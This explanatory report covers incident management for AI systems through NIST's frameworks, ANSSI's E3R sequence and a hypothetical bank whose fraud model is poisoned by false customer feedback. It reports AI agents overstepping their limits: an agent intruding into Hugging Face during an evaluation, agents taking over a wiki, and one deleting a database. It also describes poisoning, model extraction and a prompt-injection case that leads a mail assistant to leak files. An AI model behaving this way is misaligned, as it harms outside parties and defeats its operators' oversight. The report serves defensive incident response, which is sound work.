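# Incident management for AI systems: governance, detection, remediation and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

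## Background: AI systems, security teams and the two frameworks

Incident management is the organised process of detecting an attack on a computer system, deciding what to do about it, stopping it and putting a trustworthy system back into service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on the subject since 1991, most of it written for networks, servers and user accounts. AI systems give attackers new targets. An AI system consists of a model and its data, code, interfaces, infrastructure and the tools it can use. An attacker can corrupt the model by tampering with the data it learns from while every server keeps working normally.

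Two public frameworks help organize incident management. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), now in version 2.0, covers all of security risk management, from policy to recovery. E3R, a sequence devised by the French national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers only remediation, which means regaining control of a compromised system and restoring it to a sufficient working state. Neither agency wrote its framework specifically for machine learning.

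### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

A hypothetical bank uses a model to score how likely each card payment is to be fraudulent. The bank's payment software requests these scores 1,000,000 times a day through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another). Customers then confirm that flagged payments were their own or report fraud that the model missed, and the bank retrains the model on this feedback every week.

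An ML pipeline is the series of steps that collects data, trains a model, tests it, stores it and puts it into service. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides it into nineteen stages, with incident response and rollback seventeenth, just before retraining. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a white paper from a French cybersecurity cluster and a French AI association, uses seven stages borrowed from the OECD. For the bank, five parts matter most: the feedback data, the training code, the model registry (the store of approved model versions from which production systems load them), the servers that run the current version, and the API in front of them.

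Each part has its own attacks. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves. The attacker may want to make the model perform worse in general or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger and so tends to go unnoticed in ordinary testing. Training code usually depends on third-party software packages, and sometimes on a third-party model. An attacker who compromises one of those packages gets into the pipeline the next time it is installed. The registry and the servers hold the trained model as a file of numbers called weights, and an intruder who can read the file can steal it. Model extraction achieves much the same result without a break-in, because the attacker queries the API many times and trains a copy on the answers. Prompt injection hides instructions in a language model's input to make the model act against its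 operator's wishes. It does not threaten the bank's scoring model, which takes in payment records and does not follow written instructions, but it would threaten a customer-service chatbot.

Some attacks on AI systems do not require breaking in first. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA write that anyone who attacks an AI system must begin by penetrating it, and that ordinary security is there to prevent this. That is true of stealing weights, but it is hard to reconcile with their own description of training-data poisoning, which they rate as requiring only the access that the general public has. It also fits badly with the precedent they use to illustrate their method, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Tay learned from its conversations, so Twitter users needed only to send it racist messages in 2016 for it to begin posting its own.

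The attack on the bank works the same way but is harder to notice. Fraudsters open customer accounts, make payments that resemble the frauds they are planning, and confirm that any flagged payment is genuine. The model learns from this feedback to give similar payments low scores. Microsoft switched Tay off in less than 24 hours because its output was public and plainly offensive, whereas the bank takes six weeks to find out that its fraud scores are somewhat too low.

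The bank trains a new version at the start of each week, gives it that week's number, and runs it for the week. Poisoned feedback first enters the training data in week 5, and the bank discovers it at the end of week 10. The registry keeps the last eight versions.

| Model versions | Weeks in service | Training data | Registry at the end of week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Clean | Deleted |
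| 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | Clean | Kept |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | Contains poisoned feedback | Kept |

The dwell time, meaning the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery, is therefore six weeks, or 42 days. In that time, poisoned versions answer 42 million requests. Six of the eight versions in the registry are poisoned and two are clean. If the bank had discovered the compromise two weeks later, the registry would have held versions 5 to 12, all of them poisoned. The bank doesn't have this table. At the end of week 10, it knows that some feedback is false but hasn't yet worked out when the false feedback began.

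### What the security team sees and what the ML team sees

The bank's security operations centre (SOC) and its ML team could both have noticed something. The SOC watches systems for attacks and handles alerts. The data scientists and engineers on the ML team build, train and run the models.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the economics of language models in security work, describes a division of labour in which a SOC monitors and detects while a separate incident response team responds. This is the arrangement in principle, but most organisations combine the two. A SOC works from telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system records about its own activity, such as logins, network connections, and changes to accounts and permissions. Analysts compare these records with the known traces of earlier attacks and look for suspicious combinations. At the bank, they see customers log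 in with the right passwords and fill in a feedback form, which is unlikely to set off an alert.

The ML team has different evidence: the feedback, test results for each new version, and weekly changes in the spread of scores. Anyone who checked this evidence would see a cluster of new accounts that confirm nearly every flagged payment as genuine. But customers' habits change all the time, which is why the model is retrained weekly, and a team used to such changes may well mistake the effects of an attack for another one.

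The division of labour matters as much once the attack is known. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA list six measures to prevent the poisoning of training data. They assign five to the AI team and one to the cybersecurity team, which checks where the data came from and whether anyone has altered it. They make the AI and production teams responsible for cleaning the data and retraining the model. These assignments are a working group's judgement, and nobody has measured whether they are the best ones, but they agree with research on ordinary incidents. *From Hype to ROI* leaves containment, eradication and recovery out of its model of SOC work because they involve teams beyond the SOC, vary from site to site and can take weeks.

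Incident response also depends on who owns the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for response playbooks that adapt existing practice to AI and assign separate tasks to the companies that supply models and those that use them. A company using a model may have to disable an application or cut off a compromised integration, and then coordinate with the supplier. The supplier is responsible for retraining the model, freezing a training pipeline and going back to an earlier version. The bank built its own model, so it has both sets of tasks. If it had rented the model, it could have stopped using it immediately but could not have repaired it.

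### NIST's six Functions and the incident life cycle

CSF 2.0 is voluntary. NIST (2024) describes it as a set of outcomes an organisation can achieve, and leaves the specific actions to other documents. The outcomes fall under six Functions, which NIST divides into Categories and Subcategories.

Govern covers strategy, policy and who is responsible for what. Identify means understanding the organisation's assets and risks; for the bank, that requires an inventory that includes the feedback data and model versions as well as the servers. Protect means using safeguards such as access control and tested backups. Detect means finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond means acting on a detected incident, and Recover means restoring the assets and operations it affected.

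NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, has followed this scheme since its third revision in April 2025. That revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), arranges the six Functions in a life cycle with three levels. Govern, Identify and Protect form the bottom level, which covers preparation, though these Functions also serve much wider purposes than incident response. Detect, Respond and Recover form the top level, which is incident response itself. The middle level is Improvement, a Category within Identify, where the organisation analyses and ranks lessons from all six Functions and uses them to adjust the rest of the life cycle.

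The previous edition (NIST, 2012) had a simpler model with four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The last phase fed into the first, forming a cycle. Nelson and colleagues explain that they dropped this model because incidents have changed. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually finish the response and recovery within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons held until a final review come too late to be of much use.

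On the day of discovery, for example, the bank's first lesson is that nobody checks customer feedback before it goes into training. Under the 2012 cycle, the bank discusses this in the post-incident review, after the fraud model is back in service, whereas under the 2025 cycle it immediately tells whoever runs its other models that learn from customers.

The new edition gives less detail because, according to Nelson and colleagues, the particulars of incident response change too often, and vary too much between technologies, for a single static document to cover. It therefore offers little help to a team deciding what to do first and what has to wait. The guidance on AI is still limited to questions. In the May 2026 slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) separates incidents in which AI is the victim, as the bank's model is, from those in which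 it helps to deceive people or makes an attacker or defender more effective, and asks which real incidents would justify new guidance.

### E3R, the French remediation sequence

ANSSI set out to supply the order of work. In March 2023, two of its staff presented *Il faut réinventer la remédiation* (Renard and Martinelli, 2023) at a French security conference, arguing that the existing standards contained little on remediation. They said the international standard on incident response offered some concrete actions but no strategy, and NIST's 2012 guide had few details beyond the advice to work in phases. Writing on resilience covered preparation in much more depth than the remediation work itself. As a result, victims improvised, and attackers often got back in.

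The main case was the hospital at Dax, in south-western France, where attackers encrypted the systems in February 2021. With outside help, the hospital took ten days to regain a core of systems it could trust and two to three months to bring its backups into production. A year later, it still had not fully stabilised its systems, and some functions could not be recovered.

ANSSI invited public comment on its guides in April 2023 and released them in January 2024. According to the accompanying press release, *Comment remédier à une cyberattaque* (2024), the agency based the method on its own work with victims. The name E3R comes from the French words for the four activities (*endiguement*, *éviction*, *éradication* and *reconstruction*), which *Cyberattaques et remédiation* (2023) explains for senior managers. *Cyber Attacks and Remediation*, the English edition for those who run the remediation,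 uses the acronym CEER.

Three of the activities follow one another:

1. Containment slows or blocks the attack, to give the defenders time and visibility.
2. Eviction removes the attacker from the trusted core, the systems from which everything else is administered.
3. Eradication removes every remaining foothold or alteration that the attacker left elsewhere.

Reconstruction, the rebuilding of what the attack damaged or made untrustworthy, takes place alongside all three. It is a main goal after sabotage or ransomware, but mostly supports eviction and eradication after espionage.

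The order matters because defenders who clean the outlying systems while the attacker still controls the administrators' accounts will have to clean them again. ANSSI calls eviction central to the project and warns that failing at it typically leads to a cycle of breach and repair that can last months or years.

Remediation is one of three strands of the response. Crisis management sets priorities and handles communication, and investigation works out what the attacker did. The strands run in parallel and depend on each other. ANSSI's view is that a remediation project without an investigation may fail to achieve its aim. This model does not conflict with NIST's guidance, since Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle model suits them best.

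It is less certain whether E3R suits an AI system. ANSSI wrote it for information systems in general, and the first technical guide in the series covers Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and permissions. E3R also draws on ANSSI's own work, most of which concerned espionage. Renard and Martinelli put the agency's caseload at about 1,000 incidents a year, with some twenty full operations. In espionage cases, the attacker is inside the network, watches the defenders and tries to return, so eviction has a clear meaning.

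Applying the sequence to models is therefore an interpretation, made by organisations other than ANSSI. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA say that remediation of AI systems follows E3R, and they spell out all four words of the acronym. But the steps they then list are confinement, eradication, reconstruction and redeployment, and they don't explain why eviction is missing. The omission may be a mistake, or it may reflect a real difficulty, because the fraudsters in the bank's case never entered the trusted core and so there is nobody to evict from it. If they had obtained an engineer's password and altered the training data from inside, ANSSI's sequence would fit the case almost as written.

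## What counts as a security incident in an AI system

The fraudsters in the bank's case filled in a form that the bank had given them and never broke into anything, so it is not obvious that the bank has had a security incident. The bank needs to decide whether it has, because that determines whether the SOC or the ML team takes the lead.

### Events, incidents and crises

Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Each of the bank's million daily score requests is an event, and so is each customer's reply about a flagged payment. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure counts. Their guide covers only adverse events in cybersecurity, and they warn that it often takes further analysis to tell whether one indicates an incident.

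The guide uses the definition of "incident" in FISMA, a 2014 US federal information security law. An occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. All seven examples in the guide involve an attacker.

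A crisis is an incident too large for the usual teams to manage by themselves, because it threatens the organisation's main business or calls for decisions they have no authority to make. For example, poisoned feedback may well be a crisis at a bank, unless the bank can screen payments some other way for a few weeks, in which case it is an ordinary incident.

### The JCDC definition, condition by condition

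The AI version of the definition comes from a January 2025 playbook published by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between companies and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST now uses it as a working definition for attacks on AI, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026. An event counts as an incident if, "without lawful authority", it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored in any of them.

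"Actually or imminently" means the damage need not have happened yet. If the bank had found the false feedback before the training run in week 5, it would still have had an incident, even though no model would have changed.

The next condition is danger to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it works when people need it. Accuracy is not one of these properties, so a model can give bad scores while its weights stay secret, unaltered and in service. The bank's model does have an integrity problem, because someone falsified records in its training data and the weights reflect them. Raunak and Cihon list data poisoning among their examples of attacks on AI.

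"Without lawful authority" is the hardest condition to apply. It keeps ordinary work out of the definition, such as when an engineer reduces the model's availability by taking it down for authorised maintenance. The fraudsters seem to have acted without authority, because their permission to submit feedback didn't cover false feedback, and the definition doesn't require anyone to have broken an access control. An organisation that equates authority with technical permission would instead conclude that no incident had occurred. The definition doesn't mention an attacker or an intention, so in principle it could cover an employee's mistake, but NIST narrows it by placing it under the heading of "adversarial compromise".

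The list of assets includes the bank's payment software, if one accepts that the fraud model enables it, but not a system that an AI attacks from outside. The JCDC wording also lacks the second part of the FISMA definition, which covers breaches of policy.

### Harm without an attack on the AI

Raunak and Cihon propose two categories of AI incident. The first, AI under attack, covers incidents in which the AI system is the target, such as poisoning, prompt injection, model theft and compromised suppliers. The second, misuse or malfunction, covers harm caused by the system's development, use or failure without any compromise of its own security. Examples range from a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

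NIST's categories do not depend on whether the harm was deliberate. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, presented the older division by intent at the same workshop. That division counts data drift and user error as unintentional, and poisoning and model extraction as intentional. Although the bioweapon case is deliberate, it is a malfunction under NIST's scheme because nobody attacked the model. Nelson likewise excludes AI used to deceive people from the working definition that NIST shares with the playbook.

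AI agents, models that carry out tasks with their own tools and credentials, make the gap between the categories harder to ignore. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that when NIST asked companies about agent security, Anthropic and Microsoft both replied that the definitions in FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. An agent that deletes a customer database with credentials its operator gave it has damaged availability, but it is unclear whether the agent lacked "lawful authority".

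NIST intends to fill the gap in stages. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map has no deadlines. The plan may leave out many AI incidents in ordinary businesses, since Raunak and Cihon describe the second line of work as focused on national security and public safety.

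On October 16, 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells US agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

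National Law Review (2026) defines the new term "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An event that falls short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a near-miss. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The two can overlap, as when an agent compromises someone else's system, but a control incident need not involve hacking; an agent can also cause one by making an unauthorised payment.

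"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes the actions of an agent that obeys a prompt injection or runs on a deliberately backdoored model. This suits a laboratory that wants to know whether its agent departed from its task on its own, but it is less practical for anyone who has to work out within an hour what happened.

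### Five hard cases

The definitions disagree most about cases in which nothing has obviously broken or nobody has obviously broken in.

| Case | JCDC definition | SP 800-61r3 | NIST's misuse or malfunction category | SI control incident | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with no attacker | No | No | Only if harm results | No | ML team |
| Mail assistant leaks data after prompt injection | Yes | Yes | No | No | SOC |
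| Weights copied, nothing stops working | Yes | Yes | No | No | SOC |
| Employee changes a system prompt without permission | Probably | Yes | Only if the change is not an attack | No | SOC, with management |
| Another firm's agent enters the network | Only if it reaches an AI system | Yes | Yes, for the agent's operator | Yes, for the operator, if uninstructed | SOC of the firm entered |

**Accuracy falls with no attacker.** Suppose the bank's customers take up a new way of paying, and the fraud model, trained on their old habits, starts to miss fraud. Nobody has tampered with the data or the weights, so this is not a security incident under any of the definitions. It falls into NIST's second category if the missed fraud counts as harm, which it would not if NIST limited harm to national security and public safety. The ML team retrains the model on recent data, which is the right remedy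 for changed habits but would be the wrong one if the feedback had been poisoned.

**A mail assistant leaks data after prompt injection.** The assistant reads a message containing hidden instructions and forwards confidential files to a stranger. It had permission to read the mailbox and send mail, so no access control failed. The event still meets both security definitions because the person who wrote the instructions had no authority to obtain the files. The SOC leads the response because someone must find out where the files went and who else received such a message. Meanwhile, the ML team disables the assistant's ability to send mail.

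If there were no hidden instructions and the assistant simply chose the wrong recipient, the company is dealing with the authorised agent that Anthropic and Microsoft were worried about. This may be a control incident, if the action was significant and broke limits the company had set, or an ordinary malfunction. In the first hour, the company has only a message in the sent folder, which looks the same in all three cases.

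**Copying a model's weights without permission is a security incident even if the model keeps working.** If a thief copies the bank's fraud model, the bank still receives its scores, but the JCDC definition applies because the weights are no longer confidential. An earlier wording, which SecurityWeek reported from a 2024 CISA exercise, would have excluded this theft because it described incidents "significant enough to cause disruption to the system's behavior" and to require intervention. The 2025 wording is better here because the victim has good reason to respond to a theft even when it disrupts nothing.

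It is less clear whether model extraction through the API counts as a security incident. The attacker is a customer who sends permitted queries, and whether he acts without lawful authority depends largely on the terms of use. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack on AI, but they classify distillation (training one model on another's answers) as misuse when someone uses it to make an uncensored version. The same queries could therefore fall into either category, depending on what the customer means to do with the copy.

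**An employee changes a system prompt.** A system prompt is an operator's standing instructions to a language model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up South African racial politics and "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions from users of the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made it. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated internal policies and bypassed the existing review of prompt changes. The company began publishing its prompts and promised further checks.

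The change damaged the integrity of the AI system, since the prompt is part of it. Whether the employee lacked lawful authority under the JCDC wording is open to argument, because he may have had every technical permission he needed. SP 800-61r3 covers the change either way, because bypassing a required review violates a procedure. An organisation writing its own definition therefore has good reason to keep the policy clause. The October definition does not apply, because someone instructed Grok, whether one regards the employee as the operator or as an adversary. The SOC has to establish who made the change and what else that person altered, the ML team restores the prompt, and management deals with the employee.

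**Another firm's agent enters the network.** In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had concluded that an autonomous agent was carrying out the attack but did not know which model the agent used. It still handled the case as an intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had occurred during an evaluation of its own models.

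OpenAI's staff and the public learned a great deal about the cause from that announcement, but it did not change how the incident was classified at Hugging Face, because someone or something had still read data without permission. The distinction between source and target is therefore useful mainly to the firm that runs the agent, which has to stop it and find out why it acted. The victim has to protect its data and credentials, and can do most of that without knowing whose agent it was.

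TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, argues that the October document neglects organisations in this position. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October 2026, and by the author's count about half reached an outside party. One victim was the Medicare portal of the Australian government agency Services Australia. The document is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and none of these outside parties was doing either at the time. The author also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection and backdoored models, which are obvious dangers to a business that runs agents it did not build.

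The complaint about the audience is the stronger of the two. A victim doesn't need the term "control incident", because SP 800-61r3 already covers an intrusion by anybody's agent, as well as prompt injection. The JCDC definition fits the Medicare portal less well, since a government portal is not an AI system. The October practices ask the agent's operator to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those who were not the final target. But they offer little to those who are notified, and the notice can come late. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, and logs are typically kept for 90 days. An organisation with that policy would have had six days to save the first records.

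### Labelling an incident before its cause is known

OpenAI handled two cases in 2026 differently, depending on whether it classed them as security incidents. It treated the Hugging Face case as one. In the statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says it followed a traditional response playbook, started work with the victim immediately and went public the next day. Earlier that year, its agents had also taken over a little-used German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, and did not disclose it until Reuters had reported it. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), the company explained that the case did not amount to a security incident and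 resembled behaviour it had already described.

The cases differed in severity as well as in name, so the label cannot explain the whole difference, but only one label came with a procedure. OpenAI conceded that no clear standard existed for reporting misalignment, and in September it adopted its own framework. Researchers now report such cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes. Outside rules had the same gap. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki case fits neither category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

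Waiting until the cause is certain is impractical. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists the difficulty of working out causes from observable behaviour among the main obstacles to understanding AI incidents. An AI system may also respond differently to similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The test of "uninstructed" action is especially hard to apply. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports an analysis, sponsored by the identity-security firm BeyondTrust, arguing that an agent's intent is usually unknown when the incident occurs. The investigator has an identity, its permissions and a log of its actions. BeyondTrust sells products that manage identities and permissions, but the point about timing holds regardless.

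A provisional rule should therefore start from effects, which the teams can observe, and leave causes for later:

1. If someone or something may have read, altered or blocked data or a system without permission, the organisation opens a suspected security incident and the SOC leads, even if there is no known attacker.
2. If an agent that the organisation runs has acted outside its task, the SOC and the ML team open a suspected control incident together. They look for injected instructions as well as for a fault in the agent.
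3. If the only effect is wrong or harmful output, the ML team opens a suspected malfunction and tells the SOC.

In all three cases, nobody deletes logs, data or model versions until both teams have agreed on a cause. A single credible sign of outside interference is enough to reclassify a suspected malfunction as a suspected security incident. Changing the label back requires an explanation of what caused the effect, and failing to find an attacker is not enough. The teams should also set a time to review the label, perhaps a day later, because provisional labels otherwise tend to become permanent.

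One change is deliberately easier than the other because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If the bank treats a change in customers' habits as an attack, it wastes a few days of analysts' time and delays a retraining. If it treats the poisoning as a change in habits, it retrains on more false feedback and answers another 7 million requests a week with a poisoned model. Within two weeks, it also loses the last clean versions from its registry.

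The rule produces false alarms, because models that learn from customers often lose accuracy, mostly for innocent reasons. A SOC that took charge each time would soon stop paying attention, so the third step leaves the ML team in the lead and requires only a message to the SOC and a halt to deletions. At the end of week 10, the bank is past that step. It knows that some of its feedback is false, so it has a suspected security incident under the first step, although every account involved belongs to a customer and the bank cannot yet name any fraudster.

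## Who decides: the crisis unit and its duties

From the end of week 10 the SOC leads the bank's response, but it soon faces decisions it has no authority to make. Someone must decide whether to start the next weekly training run and whether to switch off the fraud model, which still answers a million requests a day. Switching it off would mean either letting payments through with weaker screening or holding up honest customers. Someone may also have to inform a regulator. To make such decisions, an organisation sets up a crisis unit, a temporary group from several departments that directs the response to a major incident.

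### Why neither team can run the response alone

Each team sees only part of the evidence. The SOC can block accounts and preserve records, but it doesn't know which model version would be safe to restore. The ML team can work that out, given time, but it rarely works nights. It also built the model, so it has a reason to hope for an innocent explanation.

Neither team can decide how much extra fraud the bank is willing to accept for a week, and neither can confirm alone that a repair has worked. ANSSI, in its guide for those who run the remediation, treats a service as restored only when the business department finds that it works as expected. The agency has seen technical teams declare a service back to normal while its users still couldn't work. This mistake is easier to make with a model, because after a faulty repair the fraud model would still return a score within the usual range for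 every payment, and only the staff who handle fraud claims would notice anything wrong.

AI experts and cybersecurity experts also know little of each other's work. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), its account of a crisis exercise it ran during the Paris AI summit, starts from the observation that the two groups do not cooperate enough. Even public alerts about new vulnerabilities are a problem, and participants wanted data scientists to be able to understand and use them.

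A crisis unit takes people away from their ordinary work, so a fault in a minor tool does not justify one. The bank convenes its unit on the first evening. The bank still has the fixed rules it used to screen payments before it had a model, but they miss much of the fraud that the model catches, and nobody expects them to be good enough for more than a few days.

### The seats

The bank's unit has eight seats, each with a named stand-in, because an incident may begin on a holiday and last for weeks.

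| Seat | What this person decides or supplies | First task at the bank | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Sets priorities, settles conflicts, answers to senior management | Stop or allow the week 11 training run | Deputy on the on-call rota |
| SOC | Investigates accounts, logins and systems | Find the accounts that sent false feedback | SOC shift lead |
| Model owner | Answers for the model's behaviour and leads its repair | List what changed between versions 3 and 10 | Senior ML engineer |
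| Data engineer | Knows where the training data comes from and who can write to it | Copy the feedback store and lock the copy | Another engineer from the data team |
| Business owner | Knows what the bank can do without the model, and at what cost | Estimate fraud losses under the fixed rules | Deputy head of card payments |
| Legal | Works out notification duties and deals with the police | Write down when the bank became aware | Outside law firm |
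| Communications | Prepares messages for customers, staff and the press | Draft a reply for customers with delayed payments | Duty press officer |
| Supplier contact | Knows the contracts and can reach the suppliers at night | Ask the cloud host to keep its logs | Deputy in purchasing |

Most of these roles also appear in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI wants a response team to include engineers who know the model, data scientists who understand the pipeline, security analysts, lawyers, business representatives and communications specialists. Separating the model owner from the data engineer matters in a poisoning case because the person who can explain why a score fell often doesn't know which systems can write to the feedback store.

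ANSSI warns against putting one person in charge of crisis management, the investigation and the remediation. In a major incident, the work is usually too much for one person, and the tasks require different skills. At the bank, the incident lead manages the crisis, the SOC runs the investigation and the model owner runs the repair. AI adds another reason to separate these roles. The cause may lie in the ML team's own work, or in a change one of its members made, and a model owner who ran the investigation would then be judging colleagues.

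A company of thirty people cannot assign a different person to each of the crisis unit's eight roles, so it can reasonably ask one person to handle both legal matters and suppliers, or one engineer to cover both the model and the data. It should still find somebody outside the ML team to lead the investigation, even if that means paying an outside firm.

Technical plans neglect the business owner's role more often than any other. ANSSI wants each service restoration team to include a manager, someone from IT who knows the architecture, someone who knows the business process, and any technical experts the work requires. Without the business representative, the bank's engineers might spend three days restoring scores for a type of payment that accounts for a tiny share of its fraud.

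### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI's framework includes a sample table of responsibilities. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the work. The commander consults the lawyers first and keeps the communications staff informed. The table has no column for the SOC or the business owner, although CoSAI tells organisations to adapt it. Leaving out the business owner is a serious gap for a fraud model, because the owner is the one who knows what happens to payments when the model stops producing scores.

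CoSAI also recommends that organisations settle decision thresholds and the authority to disable a model before an incident, but it leaves the thresholds to them. A workable rule for the bank gives more people the power to take steps that are cheap and easy to reverse:

1. On suspicion alone, the ML engineer on call or the SOC shift lead may pause retraining, keep new feedback out of the training data and block deletions.
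2. On credible evidence that someone has altered the running model, its data or its instructions, or that it is leaking confidential information, the incident lead may switch to a tested fallback. The lead asks the business owner for an opinion but does not need consent.
3. If there is no tested fallback, so that switching off the model would stop the service, a senior executive decides. The incident lead may act without waiting when people are in danger or data is still leaking.

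If neither the incident lead nor the deputy answers within 30 minutes, the SOC shift lead decides for them. The time limit is there because the poisoned model would answer another 250,000 requests during a six-hour search for somebody with authority.

At the end of week 10, the power to pause retraining is the most urgent, because two more weekly runs would push the last clean versions out of the registry. If an engineer has to wait for a meeting before stopping an automatic job, the bank could lose its best means of recovery.

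The incident lead also has enough evidence to switch off the model, but that may not be the right decision. The poisoned model may still detect fraud far better than the fixed rules, except for the kinds the attackers are planning. Before putting the model into service, the bank should have written a containment plan with options between leaving the model alone and removing it. The decision is easier for an AI office assistant that is leaking files, because employees can write their own emails for a week.

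Participants in ANSSI's exercise similarly recommended that continuity plans cover AI systems explicitly and define manual procedures to replace or bypass the AI in critical processes. They also wanted organisations to limit automatic decisions in critical settings. The incident lead's authority to switch to the bank's fixed rules is of little use if the bank has never tried them on a full day's payments.

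### A few dated objectives

In a crisis unit with eight members, each member can easily produce a separate list of things to do. ANSSI addresses this by dividing the plan into three levels and letting senior management decide only the top one.

Strategic objectives describe, in non-technical words, the situation the organisation wants to reach. Business process managers help draft them, and senior management approves them. They should be few and in order of priority, and each should have a date. The technical and business departments translate them into operational goals, which the people responsible for each sub-project break down into technical actions. In ANSSI's example, the objective "pay wages at the end of the month" leads to the operational goal of restoring the payroll software's backups within a week. One technical action under that goal is to install a server on which to restore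 them.

The bank's management might adopt three objectives:

| Strategic objective | Operational goals | Technical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep card payments running from today, within a fraud loss that the board has set | Have the fixed rules ready tonight; staff a review desk by the middle of week 11 | Load the rules into the payment software; send large payments to the desk |
| Score payments with a model the bank can trust by the end of week 12 | Date the first false feedback within five days; choose and test a model version from before that date | Copy the feedback store; compare the versions' scores on confirmed frauds |
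| Let the model learn from customers again by the end of week 16 | Have checks on incoming feedback in place by the end of week 15 | Hold back feedback from new accounts; compare it with later fraud claims |

As worded, the first objective requires the board to decide how much loss is tolerable. Engineers would otherwise make that decision by accident when they set the fixed rules, because any setting lets some fraud through and blocks some honest payments. The review desk can use the board's limit to judge how strict to be.

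The second objective requires choosing between old and recent data. ANSSI notes that old data loses value, that the attacker may have altered recent data, and that the choice of restore date often goes to the highest level. Version 4 is clean but has learned nothing since the start of week 4, while version 10 reflects the latest habits but has absorbed the most false feedback. The bank can't choose on the first evening because it doesn't yet know which versions are clean, so the deadline it sets has to leave time for the investigation.

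ANSSI wants strategic objectives to stay fixed except in exceptional circumstances, and says that changing them has a catastrophic effect on how the work is organised. It regards abandoning or redefining actions at the levels below as normal. Suppose the bank finds on day four that false feedback began earlier than it thought. The model owner may have to test a different version, but the objective and its date can stay the same.

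The same discipline gives the incident lead grounds to refuse work. ANSSI warns that teams under pressure tend to push projects they already had in mind, or to look for a single security product that will solve everything. At the bank, the ML team may see a chance to replace the whole scoring model, and the SOC may want the monitoring tool it asked for last year. Both may be good ideas, but neither gets people or money during the crisis unless it helps meet one of the three objectives.

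How much time to allow for recovery is partly a matter of policy. ANSSI describes three standard plans: restoring critical services as fast as possible with minimal security, returning to the previous state under protection, and using the incident to rebuild on better foundations. It reserves the fastest plan for extreme urgency, such as a threat to people or to the organisation's survival. The bank faces no such emergency, so it doesn't reconnect its feedback form to the training data in week 11 and accepts several weeks with a model that doesn't learn.

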